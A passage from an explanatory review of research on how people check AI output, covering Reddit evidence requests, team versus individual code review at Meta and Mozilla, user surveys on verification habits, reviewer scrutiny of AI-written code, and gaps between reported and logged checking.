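Participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the effect of the warning had merely worn off after a correct task, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Perhaps one success made people much more careless than they had been to begin with, but the six people may also have been weaker programmers or unlucky. The tasks also varied in difficulty, and participants fixed one defect only 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. The difference remained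 after the researchers allowed for difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, not conclusive.

### Popularity and requests for evidence

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, looked for signs of public checking. They collected 865 discussion threads about AI agents from two Reddit forums, r/moltbook and r/openclaw, between 1 January and 6 February 2026. In each thread, they looked for the first comment that asked for or offered evidence. They called a thread popular if its score, based on readers' votes, was in the top quarter for its forum.

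A computer identified these comments by searching for any web address or any entry on a list of words and phrases such as "source", "proof", "verify" and "according to". This method misses people who express doubt in other words and counts links that have nothing to do with evidence. It also cannot show whether anyone checked a claim privately or whether the claim was true.

Some threads had no such comment when the collection ended, but might have received one the next day. Statisticians call these waiting times right-censored, because researchers know only that each wait lasted longer than the period they observed. Leaving out censored threads can badly distort a comparison. On r/moltbook, 84% of the less popular threads had no matching comment, so a median wait calculated without them describes only the other 16%.

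The first two rows of the table give Shi and DiFranzo's results for r/moltbook. The other rows convert their figures into shares of *all* threads.

| | Popular threads (112) | Other threads (336) |
|---|---|---|
| Had a matching comment | 33% | 16% |
| Median wait, if there was one | 4.2 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Had one within 1 hour | 9% | 12% |
| Had one within 6 hours | 19% | 14% |
| Had one within 24 hours | 27% | 15% |

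Popular threads were twice as likely as other threads to contain a matching comment, and nearly as likely to have one within the first hour, although the abstract describes evidence in popular threads as delayed or absent. Their median wait was longer largely because many received their first matching comment later, whereas most other threads never received one.

On r/openclaw, matching comments were again more common in popular threads (54% compared with 35%). The median wait for the first match was 0.00 hours in both groups, so at least half of the first matches came within about 18 seconds of the post. People could hardly have read and answered the posts that fast, but automatic replies containing a link would explain the timing.

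Shi and DiFranzo describe their analysis as descriptive, and it cannot show that popularity changes how people check. They recorded the scores at the end of data collection, often long after the first request for evidence, and a comment with a useful link may itself have attracted votes. Popular threads may also attract more comments, which gives more chances of a match. Threads needed only a score of six to count as popular on r/moltbook, and three on r/openclaw.

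In the Fakey news game, players pressed "Fact Check" less often when an article showed more likes. The Reddit result can be consistent with this, because it takes only one sceptic in a thread to ask for evidence. If ten readers each have a 3% chance of asking, the chance that at least one asks is 26%. With 50 readers who each have a 1% chance, it is 39%. A larger crowd can therefore make more requests for evidence even if each member is less likely to make one. This does not help the adviser in the grants office much if she is the last person to see the draft.

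### Asking a team or a named person

Software companies keep good records of who reviewed which code. Two studies used such records to compare review requests sent to a group with requests sent to an individual. Neither study looked separately at code written by AI.

Engineers at Meta often ask a whole team to review a change to the code. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested whether it helps to name one person as well. They randomly divided about 12,500 code authors into two groups. When authors in one group asked only a team, the software also assigned one of the three people it ranked as most suitable. This reduced the time changes spent in review, including waiting for a reviewer, by 11.6%. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly.

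This is one of the few randomised workplace trials to measure a form of checking effort, though it did not measure how many errors reviewers caught. In laboratory experiments on social loafing, people who shared a task checked less, but at Meta, sharing a request seems to have delayed the review without shortening it. One possible reason is that a single acceptance was enough, so anyone who took up a team's request could expect to be its only reviewer. The paper does not report the size of the non-significant difference in viewing time, so a small effect remains possible.

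*Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) studied about 66,000 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser. It measured the errors that reviewers missed by counting reports of regressions, which are faults that break something that used to work. About a quarter of the changes caused a regression. Changes sent to a group for review caused fewer regressions than changes sent to individuals, after the researchers allowed for factors such as the size of the change. Group and individual reviews took almost the same amount of time.

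Mozilla's software often sends a change to a group automatically because of the files it affects, so requests were not assigned at random, and groups may have received code that was less likely to break. Any member of a group can also complete the review alone, so a group request is very different from asking several people to check the same code. It may instead help the most suitable person take the job. The study did not measure how much effort anyone put into checking.

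These results suggest that an office can safely let its advisers share an inbox, as long as each draft ends up with one person who knows she is responsible for it. They do not show what happens when she can see that nine colleagues have already approved it.

### How often people say they check

Most people who use generative AI say they check its answers at least sometimes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 adults in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

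Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among chatbot users, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% selectively and 11% never.

The two surveys give very different figures for "always". Kelley and colleagues asked people to answer in their own words, and 28% wrote little more than "yes", which could mean every time or now and then. Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so their sample may have been unusually careful. They also cite two larger surveys with less reassuring results. KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees relied on AI outputs without verifying their accuracy, and EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly verified what AI produced. Someone who checks only important answers could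 truthfully report both verifying selectively and relying on unverified outputs.

People also mean different things by checking. Only a quarter of the answers Kelley and colleagues collected mentioned comparing the output with other sources. Others described reading it through or looking at its grammar and tone, neither of which tests it against evidence. Some people who gave no details may also have compared the output with other sources, so the true share could be higher than a quarter.

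### Stakes, colleagues and error rates

Respondents in both surveys said they checked more when a mistake would matter. About a quarter of participants in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they adjusted their checking to the possible consequences. In the American survey, some people said they never checked because they used AI only for entertainment, while others checked everything that went to a client.

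Software developers make a similar distinction. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who supervise coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. One developer reads and approves every line of code that will become part of a larger system, while another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks had felt unimportant and so not worth much effort, which suggests participants might have caught more defects at work.

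These accounts agree with the search model and with the effect of higher pay in the maze experiment, though the small bonus in the emissions experiment had no such effect.

In their answers, people mention colleagues mainly as an audience for their work. One American respondent checked to avoid looking stupid to the people who would read the work, and another checked because company policy required it. The first reason fits the experiments in which people checked more when others could see what they had done. The surveys do not show whether people check less after learning that colleagues have accepted an answer, and the effort-norm experiments suggest that people might not notice themselves checking less.

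Developers describe being reassured when AIs agree. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gives the same prompt to two agents and is more confident when their reports are similar. However, the two agents may miss the same errors.

Several developers also relied on passing tests instead of reading the code, and some trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject. This fits the search model, in which slow searchers gain less from checking, but the agent's errors are then likely to go unnoticed. By contrast, one of Ryser and colleagues' participants would never trust a chatbot on an important question outside their own knowledge.

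Some respondents wanted to know how often AI is wrong. One American asked which categories were more reliable and what percentage of answers contained errors. Participants in the German and Swiss survey suggested a score showing how likely each answer was to be right. In the experiments, an overall accuracy rate barely changed how people judged an AI's answers about faces, but accurate figures for individual statements helped people decide where to search. An accuracy rate for each category, such as deadlines, might be a practical compromise.

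When Kelley and colleagues showed respondents sample messages, they preferred advice to check the results over general reminders that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. The researchers measured which messages people preferred, so the advice may not make anyone check more.

### What reviewers of AI-written code report

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 people who review code. They asked each person the same questions about code written by people and code written mainly by AI. About half (50.9%) said they applied stricter scrutiny to AI-written code, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving it. The "stricter scrutiny" option appeared only in the questions about AI, so there is no matching figure for human-written code.

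Respondents did not report using more methods to check complicated code when AI had written it. They chose an average of 2.90 methods for AI-written code and 3.03 for human-written code, though the methods they chose differed.

| What reviewers said they did | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Run or inspect tests | 52% | 65% |
| Rewrite some of the code to verify it | 11% | 21% |
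| Work through the code in their head | 56% | 46% |
| Ask the author, or the person who prompted the AI, to clarify | 71% | 50% |
| Trust the author's reasoning, or trust the AI's code if tests pass | 53% | 15% |
| Withhold approval while a doubt remains | 19% | 44% |

For AI-written code, reviewers reported more practical testing and less reliance on explanations. The last row concerns acceptance, not checking.

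For human-written code, 78% of respondents said that the author's track record affected their initial trust. For AI-written code, 58% named the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and 32% the reputation of the AI tool. Reviewers thus seem to care more about a responsible person's record than about the software's. If nobody clearly took responsibility for a change, 29% said they would stop reviewing AI-written code until they had more information, compared with 15% for human-written code.

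Experiments provide less support for the claim of stricter scrutiny. In one described by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a small code change. Labeling the change as a person's or an AI's work had no clear effect on their decisions. In another, 28 students did more to validate code when they knew an AI had written it. These results could both be right, because the first experiment measured acceptance and the second measured checking. A low opinion of AI does not guarantee careful correction, as shown by the teachers who distrusted an AI but changed its harsh grades less.

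Evidence from records of real projects is also mixed. Studies that Rahman and colleagues cite found that many changes submitted by AI agents received no human review, but also that people went through more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds may have happened because people checked the AI-written code more closely or because it had more problems to fix.

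### Comparing what people say with what they do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues recorded which web pages people opened while judging six chatbot answers. Readers can compare these results with what participants in Ryser and colleagues' study said about themselves.

| | Always | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they verified chatbot answers | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Opened an ordinary web page when judging six answers | 41% | 27% | 32% |

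The figures for "always" are similar, but far more people never checked than the survey suggests. The samples and tasks differed, and people who opened no page may have checked with another AI tool or their own knowledge. The six questions also had similar stakes, so people who check only important answers had no reason to check some and not others. Asking people about their habits and then logging their checks on both important and trivial tasks would give a fairer comparison.

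People can also contradict themselves when they describe their habits. Some participants in Ryser and colleagues' study said they always verified a chatbot's answers, but also said they accepted its summaries without question. They may not have considered that a summary could be wrong.

Many people say they check when something looks suspicious. About 11% of those who answered Kelley and colleagues gave as a reason either this or a conflict with what they already knew. Relying on suspicion works only if errors look different from correct answers. The hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me* did not, and in both *The Decision to Verify* and the emissions experiment, people checked wrong answers no more than right ones. People in some other experiments did better, so suspicion helps somewhat, but people who rely on it miss many errors.

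Self-reports may be more useful for following one person across tasks than for comparing people. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rated how thoroughly they had checked each task. When they gave a task a higher rating than they normally did, they had usually spent longer on it and run the code more often. But people who gave high ratings in general were not reliably more thorough than people who gave low ones.

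Some people also say they check less as they gain experience. One American respondent used to check the results but came to trust them over time, and a participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews described the same change. This agrees with the experiment on chemical products, in which people checked less after a colleague had made almost no errors. Checking less could be a sensible response to a good system or the result of errors that nobody noticed. To tell which, researchers would need to follow the same users for months, recording how often they approve an agent's actions, what they inspect first and how many of the approved actions later prove wrong.
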